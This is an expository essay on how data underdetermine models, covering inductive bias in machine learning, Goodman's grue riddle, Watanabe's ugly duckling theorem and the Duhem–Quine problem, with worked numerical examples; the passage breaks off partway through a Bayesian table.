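# The underdetermination of data and the role of inductive bias

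## What does it mean for data to underdetermine a model?

Data underdetermine a model when more than one model is compatible with them. Philosophers of science use the idea to ask how far evidence can settle the choice between theories. Statisticians and computer scientists face the same problem when many rules fit the same examples and a program must return one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* opens with the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She cannot have bought six oranges, which would cost $12. But she may have bought eight apples and one orange, six and two, four and three, or two and four, since each combination costs $10.

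Data can underdetermine the answer to one question while fixing the answer to another. Each orange costs two dollars, so the number of apples is even in all four baskets. The total is therefore enough to show that she did not buy exactly five apples, but not to show how many oranges she bought.

### The basic terms

The observation in this example is the total on the receipt, together with the two prices. A model is one specific description of how the observation arises, so each possible basket is a model. (A scientific model of wide scope is usually called a theory.) The hypothesis class is the set of models that the learner, whether a person or a program, can consider. Here it contains every basket of whole fruit with at least one apple and at least one orange. If the shop also sold pears at $1, a learner who took pears into account would have a larger hypothesis class, and more baskets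 would fit the same $10 total.

The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to the observed data. A total of $10 has probability one under each of the four baskets and probability zero under a basket with six oranges. A prior is the set of probabilities that the learner assigns to the models before taking the data into account. Suppose that an acquaintance of the shopper, before seeing the receipt, assigns 10% to the basket with four oranges, 5% to each of the other three, and the remaining 75% to baskets that cost some other amount. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The four-orange basket now has a probability of 40%, and each of the other three has 20%. The receipt has made all four baskets four times as probable, so the four-orange basket is still twice as probable as each of the others, as it was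 in the prior.

The ranking therefore comes from the prior, and a sceptic will ask what justifies it. Psillos (2005), in *Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis*, regards this as the more interesting form of the problem. Bayesians often reply that people with different priors will converge once they share enough evidence, but Psillos answers that the theorem behind this reply holds only under limited conditions, which ordinary science hardly meets. The baskets illustrate one way convergence can fail. As long as each new observation is equally likely under all four, the ratios in the prior do not change.

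Generalization is success on cases that were not in the data used for learning. For example, suppose the shopper fills the same basket every week and the shop changes its prices.

| Apples | Oranges | Total this week | Total if the two prices swap | Total if both prices double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | $10 | $17 | $20 |
| 6 | 2 | $10 | $14 | $20 |
| 4 | 3 | $10 | $11 | $20 |
| 2 | 4 | $10 | $8 | $20 |

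If both prices double, a learner will predict next week's total correctly whichever of the four baskets it picks. But if the prices swap, only one basket gives the right total, and this week's receipt doesn't show which one.

### Inductive bias

We can deduce what she bought if we also assume that she always buys as many oranges as she can while leaving enough money for at least one apple. Five oranges would use up the whole $10, so she bought four. They cost $8, and the remaining $2 paid for two apples. If the prices swap next week, the same fruit will cost $8.

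The assumption did not come from the receipt. If the learner had assumed instead that she buys as few oranges as she can, the same receipt would have led just as validly to eight apples, one orange and a total of $17 next week. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one model over another that fits the data equally well.

Tom Mitchell, an American computer scientist, gave the term a precise definition built on this link with deduction. Let L be a learner, D the data it has learned from, and x a new case. Write L(x, D) for the learner's conclusion about x. Mitchell identifies the bias of L with a minimal set of assertions, B, that makes the following hold for every new case x, whatever the true rule may be and whatever data it has supplied:

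(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ L(x, D)

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⊢ means that the statement on its right follows deductively from those on its left. In the shop example, D is this week's receipt and x is the new price list. B is the claim about her taste for oranges, along with the claim that her habits stay the same, and L(x, D) is the predicted total of $8. "Minimal" means that B contains no assertions that the deduction does not need.

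This definition does not require B to be true. A learner with a false bias still has a bias, and will reason validly from it to wrong answers. The learner also doesn't have to contain B explicitly. For example, a program could try baskets in order, starting with those that have the most oranges, and stop at the first one that costs $10. No line of its code describes the shopper's tastes, but the definition still applies because the output is the same as if someone had written the assumption in.

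A more cautious learner would answer only when all the remaining baskets give the same answer. It would report that the number of apples is even and decline to predict next week's total under swapped prices. Even this learner has a bias, because it assumes that the true basket is in its hypothesis class. If she bought a pear, its answer about the apples may be wrong.

*Decision Tree Learning*, a set of course notes from Montana State University, distinguishes a restriction bias, which excludes some models outright, from a preference bias, which ranks the models that fit without excluding any. Someone who believes that the shop sells oranges only in bags of three has a restriction bias, and concludes that the shopper bought three oranges and four apples. Someone who favours baskets with more oranges has a preference bias, and settles on four oranges and two apples. Suppose that the prices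 then swap and the same basket comes to $14. Both learners were wrong, since only the basket with two oranges fits both receipts. The learner with the preference can switch to that basket, but the one with the restriction has no model left. This supports the notes' view that a preference bias is generally better, though a restriction that happens to be true reaches the answer with less data. The online textbook ArtInt also describes a search bias, where the result depends on the order in which an algorithm looks through the candidates, as it did for the program that began with the most oranges.

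### Kinds of underdetermination

Suppose a friend had predicted six oranges and two apples. At the listed prices this basket costs $14, so the $10 receipt seems to refute the prediction. But the shop may have been offering three oranges for the price of two, in which case six oranges would cost $8 and the whole basket $10. Predicting the total requires an auxiliary assumption, a background claim about prices, and the mismatch alone does not show whether the basket or the prices are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem holist underdetermination. A prediction has failed, but the failure does not show which belief to give up. The four baskets illustrate contrastive underdetermination, in which no prediction has failed and several rivals fit the same evidence. Solving one problem need not solve the other, since a learner who is certain that there was no special offer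 still has four baskets to choose from.

Ties also differ in how long they last. The philosopher Larry Sklar introduced the term transient underdetermination for rivals that current evidence supports equally well but later evidence could separate. The four baskets are in this position if the prices are about to swap. Tulodziecki's *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* describes a scientific case, the long rivalry between the particle and wave theories of light. Both offered explanations of refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one medium into another. The white spot experiment ended the tie by showing a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, as the wave theory predicts.

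Underdetermination is permanent if no possible evidence could resolve it. The shop example comes close if an orange always costs exactly twice as much as an apple. When apples cost p dollars, a basket of a apples and o oranges costs p(a + 2o), which is 10p for all four baskets. A thousand such receipts would not distinguish the baskets any better than one. But looking into the bag would show which basket it holds, so the underdetermination is permanent only if receipts are the only possible evidence. Anyone who calls a case of underdetermination permanent should therefore say which observations count as possible.

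Some rival models differ in their predictions about observable cases that nobody has checked yet, as the baskets do for next week's total. Rival causal models often differ in this way. The encyclopedia mentions a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or neglect at home may cause both. All three models predict the correlation, but they differ on what would happen if someone took the games away. Other rivals are empirically equivalent, which means they make the same predictions about everything that anyone could observe. For example, Newton's mechanics gives the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or drifts at a constant speed in some direction. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen made this a standard example.

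The philosopher of science John Earman has argued that we have more reason to worry about inferences to unobservable things than about inferences to observable things that nobody has yet observed. Psillos doubts that this distinction matters so much, because scientists rely on explanatory reasoning in both cases, and an argument that discredits it for electrons would also discredit it for unseen emeralds.

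Claims of underdetermination differ in strength, and much confusion comes from defending a weak claim and then drawing conclusions from a strong one. The weakest is the logical point that, for any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many incompatible theories entail it. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, accepts this and considers it nearly harmless, since it shows only that nobody can deduce a theory from data. He separates it from two claims about evidential support. On the nonuniqueness thesis, every theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well. On the egalitarian thesis, the evidence supports every theory as well as any of its rivals. The receipt is an instance of nonuniqueness because it leaves four possible baskets, but it does not support the egalitarian thesis because it eliminates a great many others.

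Six oranges are still logically possible if there was a special offer, as the friend suggested. But Laudan's central complaint is that people treat what is logically possible as though it were reasonable. If the shop displayed no offer and the cashier remembers none, the friend's explanation is much less credible. Tulodziecki makes a similar point about the claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A sufficiently elaborate hoax theory can entail all the photographs and testimony, but the evidence still decisively favors the landing.

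In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) reserves "underdetermination thesis" for the very strong claim that every theory is certain to have rivals that all possible evidence would confirm at least as well. A current shortage of evidence does not establish this thesis, and neither do scattered examples in which one part of a theory cannot be tested. Norton thinks the thesis is little more than speculation. His criticism does not affect the four-baskets example, because a learner who must predict next week's total from this week's receipt has a problem whether or not every theory in physics has such a rival.

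### Hume's problem of induction

Underdetermination is easily confused with the older problem of induction, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume set out in 1739 and again in 1748. People expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because similar loaves have done so, and Hume asked what reasoning supports this inference. According to Henderson's reconstruction in *The Problem of Induction*, the inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and only two kinds of argument could support that assumption. A demonstrative argument, one from pure reason, cannot support it, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. An argument from experience cannot either, because every such argument already relies on the assumption. Hume attributed these inferences to custom, a habit of mind that repeated experience produces.

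Hume asked why any extrapolation is justified, whereas the problem of underdetermination is why a learner should make one extrapolation rather than another. Hume would ask what reason there is to think that the shopper will fill the same basket next week. If we grant that she will, we set his doubt aside, but four predictions still remain for the week when the prices swap. Norton draws much the same distinction, noting that someone who denies that induction is ever justified has no need to ask further whether it picks out a unique theory. Laudan's term "Humean underdetermination" can mislead, because it refers to the logical point about finite evidence, which is a much more modest claim than Hume's own.

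### From Mill to Mitchell

The nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill stated the contrastive problem in *A System of Logic*. He wrote that accounting for all the known phenomena does not make a hypothesis probably true, because two conflicting hypotheses sometimes do this about equally well, and there may be "a thousand more which are equally possible" that human minds are not equipped to conceive. In modern terms, Mill noticed that a human investigator's hypothesis class is limited and may not contain the truth.

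Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing at the start of the twentieth century, made the same point about light. Evidence against the particle theory does not prove the wave theory, since light might be some third thing nobody has imagined. He is better known for the holist argument that physicists always test hypotheses in groups. He still trusted their "good sense" to decide when to abandon a hypothesis.

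In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the holist argument from physics to all human knowledge, including logic and mathematics. He also explained more fully how people choose which revisions to make to their beliefs. They prefer revisions that are simple, familiar in kind, wide in scope and fruitful, and they disturb their existing beliefs as little as they can. These criteria are preference biases, although Quine did not call them that. A few years later Nelson Goodman used a riddle about the colour of emeralds to pose more precisely the question of which patterns in past observations to project onto new ones.

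Mitchell brought the issue into computer science in 1980, with a paper on the need for biases in learning generalizations. He defined a bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. Gordon and desJardins, who later proposed a broader definition, quote this one. Duhem's good sense and Quine's taste for simplicity both fit it. But a programmer cannot rely on good sense, because something in the program has to determine which of the rules consistent with the examples it returns. The programmer can then write that bias down, change it, and measure how the predictions change.

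## Why does more data not single out one rule?

A programmer might hope to avoid choosing a bias by collecting examples until only one rule fits them. Suppose a program has to find the rule that connects two numbers, x and y, and has three exact observations. When x was 1, y was 1; when x was 2, y was 2; and when x was 3, y was 3. The obvious rule is y = x. But the following rule fits just as well, whatever number we put in place of c:

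y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

At x = 1 the first bracket is zero, so the added term is zero and y = 1. Likewise, the second bracket is zero at x = 2 and the third at x = 3. At x = 4 the brackets are 3, 2 and 1, so y = 4 + 6c.

| c | y at x = 1, 2, 3 | y at x = 2.5 | y at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.125 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.6875 | 1 |
| 16 | 1, 2, 3 | −3.5 | 100 |

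The prediction at x = 4 can be any number v, because we can set c to (v − 4)/6. The rules also disagree between the observed points, as the column for x = 2.5 shows.

Now suppose the program observes that y is 4 when x is 4. Then 4 + 6c must equal 4, so c is zero and y = x is the only member of the family left. But another family fits all four observations:

y = x + d(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

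These rules predict 5 + 24d at x = 5, which again can be any number. They also fit the first three observations, so they were already candidates then, although the first formula did not include them. The same construction works after any finite number of observations, so the next value is as open after a thousand observations as it was after three. In each case, we multiply together one bracket for each observed value of x and add any multiple of the product to a rule that fits.

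### What the data accomplish

The fourth observation still eliminated every rule that gives y a value other than 4 at x = 4, including all but one of the rules in the table.

Data can single out one rule if the learner restricts the hypothesis class beforehand. Suppose the program allows only straight lines, y = a + bx. The first two observations require a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 2, so b is 1 and a is 0. The third observation then tests this line. If y had been 5 at x = 3, no straight line would have fitted all three observations. A program that also allows curves with powers of x up to x³ needs four observations to fix one rule. In general, k + 1 observations at different values of x fix a polynomial whose highest power is at most k. If the program sets no limit on the powers, no finite number of observations is enough.

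A weaker restriction may still be useful. If the learner knows only that the rule belongs to the first family and that c lies between −0.05 and 0.05, it can conclude from three observations that the value at x = 4 is between 3.7 and 4.3.

A thousand points on the line y = x are better evidence for that line than three, provided the learner's prior gave it some probability. Each observation eliminates the rules that differ from the line at that point, and Bayes' rule redistributes their probability among the remaining rules. But some of the remaining rules follow the line for a thousand points and leave it at the next one. As with the four baskets, the data do not change how probable such a rule is relative to y = x.

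### Goodman's new riddle

Rival rules can have exactly the same form, so dismissing the rival curves because they look contrived would not eliminate every rival. Goodman described such a pair in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Let t be some future moment, say the start of 2050. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue.

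Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, which means that it is either green and first examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. These emeralds therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The two rules differ only for emeralds not examined before 2050, which are green under the first rule and blue under the second. Examining more emeralds before 2050 does not help, since each new green one fits both rules.

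The definition does not require any stone to change colour. A green emerald examined today will still be grue in 2060 even if it stays green for ever. We could also replace "blue" in the definition with "red" or "soft", and the same emeralds would then be instances of a generalization which implies that emeralds first examined later will be red or soft.

The usual first objection is that "grue" is not a proper colour word because its definition mentions a time. Goodman answered with a companion word, "bleen". An object is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green.

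| When someone first examines the object | In our words | In the other vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Before t | green | grue |
| Before t | blue | bleen |
| After t or never | green | bleen |
| After t or never | blue | grue |

People who grew up with the words in the last column would define an object as green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen. So whether a definition mentions a time depends on the words we start from, and the complaint applies equally to "green" and "grue".

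The curves have the same symmetry. Suppose a learner records z = y − (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) instead of y. The rule with c = 1 then becomes z = x, and our straight line y = x becomes a cubic. A preference for simple formulas therefore favors a particular rule only once we have chosen what to measure.

One might object that people can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but need the date to tell whether it is grue. A spectrometer, which measures the wavelengths in light, can also detect green without the date. The defender of grue can reply that "wavelength" and "looks the same" must be translated into grue-like terms too. But then the symmetry between green and grue has to hold for light, instruments and eyes as well as for emeralds.

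Philosophers had long known that a past pattern can continue in many ways. In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, Norton (2004) argues that Goodman's new claim was that no account of induction could ever favour one continuation, since any evidence for green must favour grue equally. That claim needs a perfect symmetry between grue and green. In ordinary cases the wider facts break the symmetry, and an account of induction can use them. If everything did respect the symmetry, the two descriptions could differ only by some fact that nobody could express. Norton compares this with everything doubling in size overnight, along with every related physical quantity. Nobody could detect such a change, and it is doubtful that anything would have changed.

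This is a good reply to the claim that nothing could ever favour green, but it is less help to a learner who has to decide which wider facts will continue to hold. Emeralds owe their colour to traces of chromium or vanadium, for example, which gives us a reason to expect the next one to be green. But we have checked the link between those elements and the colour only in the past, so our evidence also fits a rival generalization on which the link holds for samples examined before t and fails for the rest.

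Another reply is that an examined green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it, but would not have been grue. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, describes this as one of the most popular answers to the puzzle. The reply does show something odd about the grue generalization: if examining a stone makes no difference to its colour, then all emeralds can be grue only if people happen to examine every green one before t and none of the blue ones. But our reason for thinking that examination makes no difference, and that people do not select stones in this way, is again past experience. The reply gives good grounds for expecting green to someone who already generalizes from that experience in the ordinary way.

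### Entrenchment, kinds and natural properties

Goodman argued that we should still expect the next emerald to be green. To "project" a word, in his usage, is to extend it from examined cases to unexamined ones, and a word is "entrenched" if people have often projected it, or another word that applies to the same things. When two generalizations conflict and both fit every case so far, Goodman's rule favours the one with the better entrenched words. People have often projected "green" and almost never "grue", so the rule favours the generalization that all emeralds are green.

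Entrenchment distinguishes the two vocabularies because they have different histories of use, even if their definitions mirror each other. Goodman argued that a new term can inherit entrenchment from related terms already in use, so entrenchment need not count against a scientific term such as "electron", which had no history when physicists introduced it.

Entrenchment describes which generalizations people accept, but gives no independent reason to think that they are true. The past success of "green" does not favor it over "grue", since everyone who correctly predicted that an emerald would be green could have predicted just as correctly that it would be grue. In a community that had projected "grue" for centuries, people following the same rule would expect unexamined emeralds to be blue. Goodman accepted that valid induction depends on how people have used language. Entrenchment is therefore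 a preference bias that comes from past usage.

Quine looked for the origin in biology. In a passage quoted in *Natural kind*, he points out that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. No two stimuli are exactly the same, so a reward for one can affect behaviour towards another only if the animal already treats some stimuli as more alike than others: "Without some such prior spacing of qualities, we could never acquire a habit". On this view, people expect emeralds to be green rather than grue because their innate sense of similarity groups green things into a kind, but not grue things.

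Quine also used kinds to explain another puzzle. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a green leaf is an instance of the second statement. Yet nobody learns about ravens by looking at leaves. Quine argued that ravens and black things form kinds, but non-ravens and non-black things need not, since non-ravens include things as different as leaves, shoes and planets.

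In the passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine suggests that the innate sense, so far as it fits the regularities of nature, is presumably a product of natural selection. It also changes as a person grows up, and science eventually replaces it with standards based on theory. Colour shows why this replacement matters, since it is prominent in human perception but has little place in fundamental physics.

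Natural selection explains why animals have biases that worked for their ancestors. It doesn't show that these biases will keep working, because ancestors who sorted things by grue and bleen would have behaved the same way, and survived equally well, before t. We could reasonably reply, on biological grounds, that an animal would need some kind of internal clock to switch at t and that such a clock is unlikely to evolve, but this reply relies on the generalizations in question. Quine accepted this circularity because he thought philosophy has no standpoint outside science from which to justify induction, so it may as well use what science has found.

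The third reply locates the difference between green and grue in the world instead of in language or the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), to call a kind natural is to say that it reflects the structure of the world rather than human interests and actions. The American philosopher David Lewis held that properties can be natural in a similar sense, and to different degrees. If green is more natural than grue, the symmetry between the definitions no longer matters. The words "grue" and "bleen" would reflect the structure of the world poorly, however familiar they were to the people who used them.

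The distinction between natural and unnatural properties would explain why inductions about green succeed, if they do. But a learner who accepts it still has to find out which properties are natural, and every emerald examined before t fits grue as well as it fits green. In Mitchell's terms, the claim that green is natural and grue is not belongs in B, the set of assumptions that must be added to the data for the prediction to follow.

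Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, doubts that there is one general distinction. He agrees with Goodman that some kinds are relevant to some purposes, and adds that facts about nature may well make them relevant. For example, a biologist can classify animals by form and function or by evolutionary history, and the results differ. A crocodile looks more like a lizard than like a sparrow, but it shares a more recent ancestor with the sparrow. It should therefore be grouped with the lizard to predict how it moves, but with the sparrow to predict its DNA.

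### The ugly duckling theorem

Quine's proposal relies on similarity, and so does the everyday advice to expect new cases to resemble old ones. If a learner measures similarity by counting the properties two things share, without favouring any properties, then every pair comes out equally similar, as the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. He named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's story "The Ugly Duckling", because it makes an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

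Suppose two swans are white and a duckling is not, and the older swan hatched before the other two birds. We can combine "white" and "hatched first" into other properties using "and", "or" and "not". If descriptions that apply to the same birds count as one property, there are exactly eight properties in total, because each of the three birds either has a property or lacks it.

| Property | Older swan | Younger swan | Duckling |
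|---|---|---|---|
| white and not white | no | no | no |
| white and hatched first | yes | no | no |
| white and not hatched first | no | yes | no |
| not white | no | no | yes |
| white | yes | yes | no |
| hatched first or not white | yes | no | yes |
| not hatched first | no | yes | yes |
| white or not white | yes | yes | yes |

Every pair of birds has two properties in common. One is "white or not white", which all three share. The other is "white" for the two swans, "hatched first or not white" for the older swan and the duckling, and "not hatched first" for the younger swan and the duckling.

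For any number of objects, n, every pair shares the same number of properties, 2ⁿ⁻², because a property that both objects have may or may not belong to each of the other n − 2. With four objects, every pair shares four properties. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² properties belong to the first object in a pair but not the second, and another 2ⁿ⁻² belong to the second but not the first. The two objects therefore share exactly a third of the properties that at least one of them has.

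Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, proves a more general version that counts possible descriptions instead of groups of objects. A die can land in six ways, so there are 2⁶, or 64, properties that a throw can have based on its result. Any two throws with different results share 16 of them, so a one is no more like a two than like a six. Blumson points out that the problem arises in finite cases like this one, although many philosophers trace it to things having infinitely many properties.

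If we count only "white", the swans are more alike than either is to the duckling. One could exclude "hatched first or not white" on the grounds that it is not a real property. It resembles "grue", and Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proves a theorem that covers both examples. But someone has to choose which properties count, and Blumson finds that several principled ways of shortening the full list do not help. Dropping the properties that nothing has removes only the first row of the table and leaves every pair with two properties in common. Keeping only the most specific descriptions, which are the next three rows, leaves each bird with one property, and no two birds share any.

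The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a subtler restriction, which accepts properties formed with "and" but rejects those formed with "or" or "not". Suppose that a ball is red and round, and that both are properties. Then "red and round" is a property too. But "red" applies to exactly the same things as "red, or red and round", which combines two properties with "or", so the rule excludes "red". The same argument excludes "round". Blumson, following an argument by John Bacon, concludes that on Armstrong's account no object can have more than one property, and that any two different objects have a resemblance of zero. Blumson does not claim to have ruled out every possible restriction.

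Some philosophers have given up on overall similarity because of arguments like this. Blumson quotes James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny, who argue in a discussion of biodiversity that if every characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike. Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but weight them differently. Two birds' similarity score is then the total weight of the properties they share, divided by the total weight of the properties that at least one of them has. If "white" has a weight of 5 and each of the other seven properties a weight of 1, the two swans score 6/10, and each swan scores 2/10 with the duckling. If "hatched first or not white" has the weight of 5 instead, the older swan and the duckling score 6/10, and the two swans score 2/10.

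The birds are the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the weights. Goodman thought the weights reflect what matters to people in a given context, while Lewis thought they reflect how natural the properties are. Even an objective standard might not rank every pair. *Objective overall resemblance* (2025) considers an account on which many things, and perhaps all, are incomparable, meaning that neither of two objects is more similar to a third, and they are not equally similar to it either.

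Many learning programs classify a new case by finding the most similar stored case. If every property counted equally, all the stored cases that differ from the new one would tie for most similar, however many there were. The program can therefore make a prediction only if it already has a bias about which properties matter.

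## When a prediction fails, which assumption is wrong?

The rival curves and the rival claims about emeralds all fit every observation. A failed prediction seems more informative because it shows that something the learner believed is false, but it doesn't show which belief. When the receipt came to $10, the friend who predicted six oranges could reject either their assumption about the basket or their assumption about the prices, and scientists often face the same choice.

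### Duhem's argument

Let T be a theory, A the auxiliary assumptions, and O the observation that a physicist predicts from them. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Duhem's argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

(T ∧ A) ⊢ O

¬O

Therefore ¬T ∨ ¬A

The physicist can conclude that the theory or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false. To conclude that the theory is false, the physicist needs the further premise that all the auxiliary assumptions are true, which the failed prediction does not establish.

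Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* gives an example from optics. Franz Neumann had claimed that the vibrations in polarized light run parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener worked out that if this were true, two overlapping beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. The bands did not appear, and Wiener rejected Neumann's claim. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the vibrations' average energy of motion. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's claim fits the result if brightness depends instead on the energy stored in the medium as the vibrations deform it.

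A physicist can test an auxiliary assumption in a separate experiment, but that experiment relies on further assumptions, such as how its instruments work. Duhem therefore compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out which organ is at fault from symptoms that affect the whole body. The doctor cannot take the patient apart and examine each piece, as a watchmaker can with a stopped watch.

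### Foucault's experiment

Duhem's best-known example is Léon Foucault's comparison of the speed of light in air and in water. In Newton's particle theory, light bends on entering water because the water exerts forces on the particles. The theory implies that the refractive index of water, which measures this bending, equals the speed of light in water divided by its speed in air. The index is about 1.33, so light should travel about a third faster in water. The wave theory inverts the ratio, so light should travel about a quarter slower in water.

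François Arago proposed a test of whether light travels faster in air or in water, and Foucault found a way to carry it out with a rotating mirror. An observer looking through a magnifying glass would see a colourless spot and a greenish one. The greenish spot would lie to the left if light was faster in water and to the right if it was faster in air. It lay to the right, and Arago concluded that light is a wave.

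Duhem accepted the measurement but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. The result showed that at least one assumption in Newton's system of optics was false, but that could have been an assumption about the forces between light particles and water rather than the hypothesis that light consists of particles. Duhem was confident that physicists could have built a particle theory to fit the result if they had thought it worth the trouble. And as we saw, even refuting the particle hypothesis would not have proved that light is a wave. Duhem concluded that physics has no crucial experiments, meaning experiments that refute one theory and thereby establish its rival.

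Cassini (2015) defends crucial experiments against this argument. Supporters of both theories can describe Foucault's result in terms that favour neither, so they can agree on what happened and reinterpret it later if new theories arrive. Cassini also distinguishes a successful crucial experiment, which confirms one theory and disconfirms its rivals, from a decisive one. The distinction is reasonable and narrows the disagreement, because Duhem's logical argument shows only that no experiment is decisive.

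Duhem agreed that the result should have changed people's minds. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory for years by adding one correction after another, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. He was not logically required to, but Duhem thought that holding out would have shown a lack of good sense: "Pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments". Duhem admitted that good sense is vague, and that both sides in a long dispute usually claim to have it.

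### Neptune and Vulcan

Nineteenth-century astronomers twice responded to a failed prediction by proposing an unseen planet. In the first case, Uranus did not follow the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. The calculation assumed the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier dropped this assumption, kept Newton's theory, and worked out where an eighth planet would have to be. Their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846.

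The second failure concerned Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, mainly because other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the perihelion was moving too fast, based on timed observations of Mercury crossing the Sun's disk between 1697 and 1848. *The Weak Field Approximation of General Relativity* (2022) gives his discrepancy as 38 arcseconds per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. Simon Newcomb revised the figures in 1882. According to *Tests of General Relativity* (2017), he could explain 531 arcseconds per century, which left 43 unexplained. At that rate the discrepancy takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree.

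Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it, but it was not there. In 1915 Einstein derived the missing motion from general relativity. *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (2014) calculates it as 42.98 arcseconds per century. The mistake this time was in Newton's theory, rather than in an auxiliary assumption as it had been for Uranus.

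The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair of cases to argue that Duhem's good sense offers little help. In 1859 good sense would have favoured Vulcan, since the same idea had just succeeded with Neptune. Astronomers could not tell in advance which assumption was wrong, but proposing Vulcan was still sensible because it led to a further prediction they could check with a telescope.

Einstein's success also depended on auxiliary assumptions, including one about the shape of the Sun. In the 1960s Robert Dicke and colleagues claimed that the Sun bulges at its equator enough to add four arcseconds per century to Mercury's motion. The observed figure is 43, but with the bulge general relativity would predict 47. A rival theory by Carl Brans and Dicke predicted about 39 without the bulge, so the extra four would make it match the observation. *A new general relativistic contribution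 to Mercury's perihelion advance* (2018) describes this dispute and counts Mercury's motion among the high-precision confirmations of general relativity since the 1970s. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, adds that physicists gave up the Brans–Dicke theory because of a different test, which used lasers to measure the distance to the Moon.

### Quine's extension and Laudan's reply

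Duhem thought physiologists had an easier task than physicists. A physiologist who believes that the front root of a spinal nerve controls movement can cut it and see whether the animal loses movement but keeps feeling. Quine argued that we can test even such simple beliefs only as part of a larger body of belief. Philosophers now use the name "Duhem–Quine thesis" for the claim that we can test hypotheses only in groups, although Quine's version is much broader than Duhem's.

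Quine's example is the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Someone who walks down the street and sees none could give up the belief, or they could decide that they are on another street, that they are wrong about what brick looks like, or that they are hallucinating. Quine allowed changes even to logic. For example, someone could deal with puzzles in quantum mechanics by giving up the law that every statement is either true or false. He concluded that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs.

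Laudan's complaint about confusing the possible with the reasonable applies here too. The easiest way to protect a theory is to drop the auxiliary assumption behind the failed prediction without replacing it. This removes the contradiction, but the theory no longer explains whatever else the assumption helped it explain, and it loses the evidence those explanations provided. For example, an astronomer could protect Newton's theory by making no assumptions about which bodies pull on Mercury, but then couldn't predict Mercury's orbit.

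A more ambitious way to keep the theory is to find a new assumption which, together with the theory, implies what happened. Astronomers tried this when they proposed a planet, Vulcan, to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory of gravity. Laudan points out that nobody has proved that a nontrivial assumption of this kind always exists. Even when one does exist, it may not be credible.

Laudan's main historical example is an eighteenth-century dispute about the shape of the Earth. Newton's theory implied that the Earth bulges at the equator, while the followers of Descartes expected a perfect sphere or one stretched towards the poles. The Paris Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to take measurements. The scientists who assembled the results generally sympathized with the Cartesians but agreed that the Earth bulges at the equator.

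Both sides trusted the surveying methods. They also seem to have followed the rule that if two theories make conflicting predictions and the test presupposes neither theory, one should accept the theory that predicts correctly. Laudan argues that this rule and the measurements together settled the choice between Newton and Descartes. He does not claim that they proved Newton right or ruled out every other theory.

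The encyclopedia's reply on Quine's behalf is that the rule is itself one of our beliefs, so we could revise it too. A determined Cartesian could reject the rule and keep Descartes's physics. We would call this unreasonable, but we would be judging by the rule that the Cartesian rejects. The reply shows that Laudan cannot take the rules of good reasoning for granted when arguing against Quine. It does not give anyone a reason to change those rules, and the Cartesians who examined the measurements did not change them. Dietrich and Honenberger (2018), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, survey the proposed solutions and agree with Duhem that the problem's logical structure does not provide one. A rule for choosing between revisions therefore has to come from outside both logic and the failed prediction, as an inductive bias does.

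### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Bayes' rule can show how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in each assumption behind it. Suppose a scientist gives a theory a prior probability of 0.9 and an auxiliary assumption a prior probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. An experiment then gives a result that is impossible if both are true and equally likely under the other three combinations of true and false.

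| Theory | Auxiliary assumption | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
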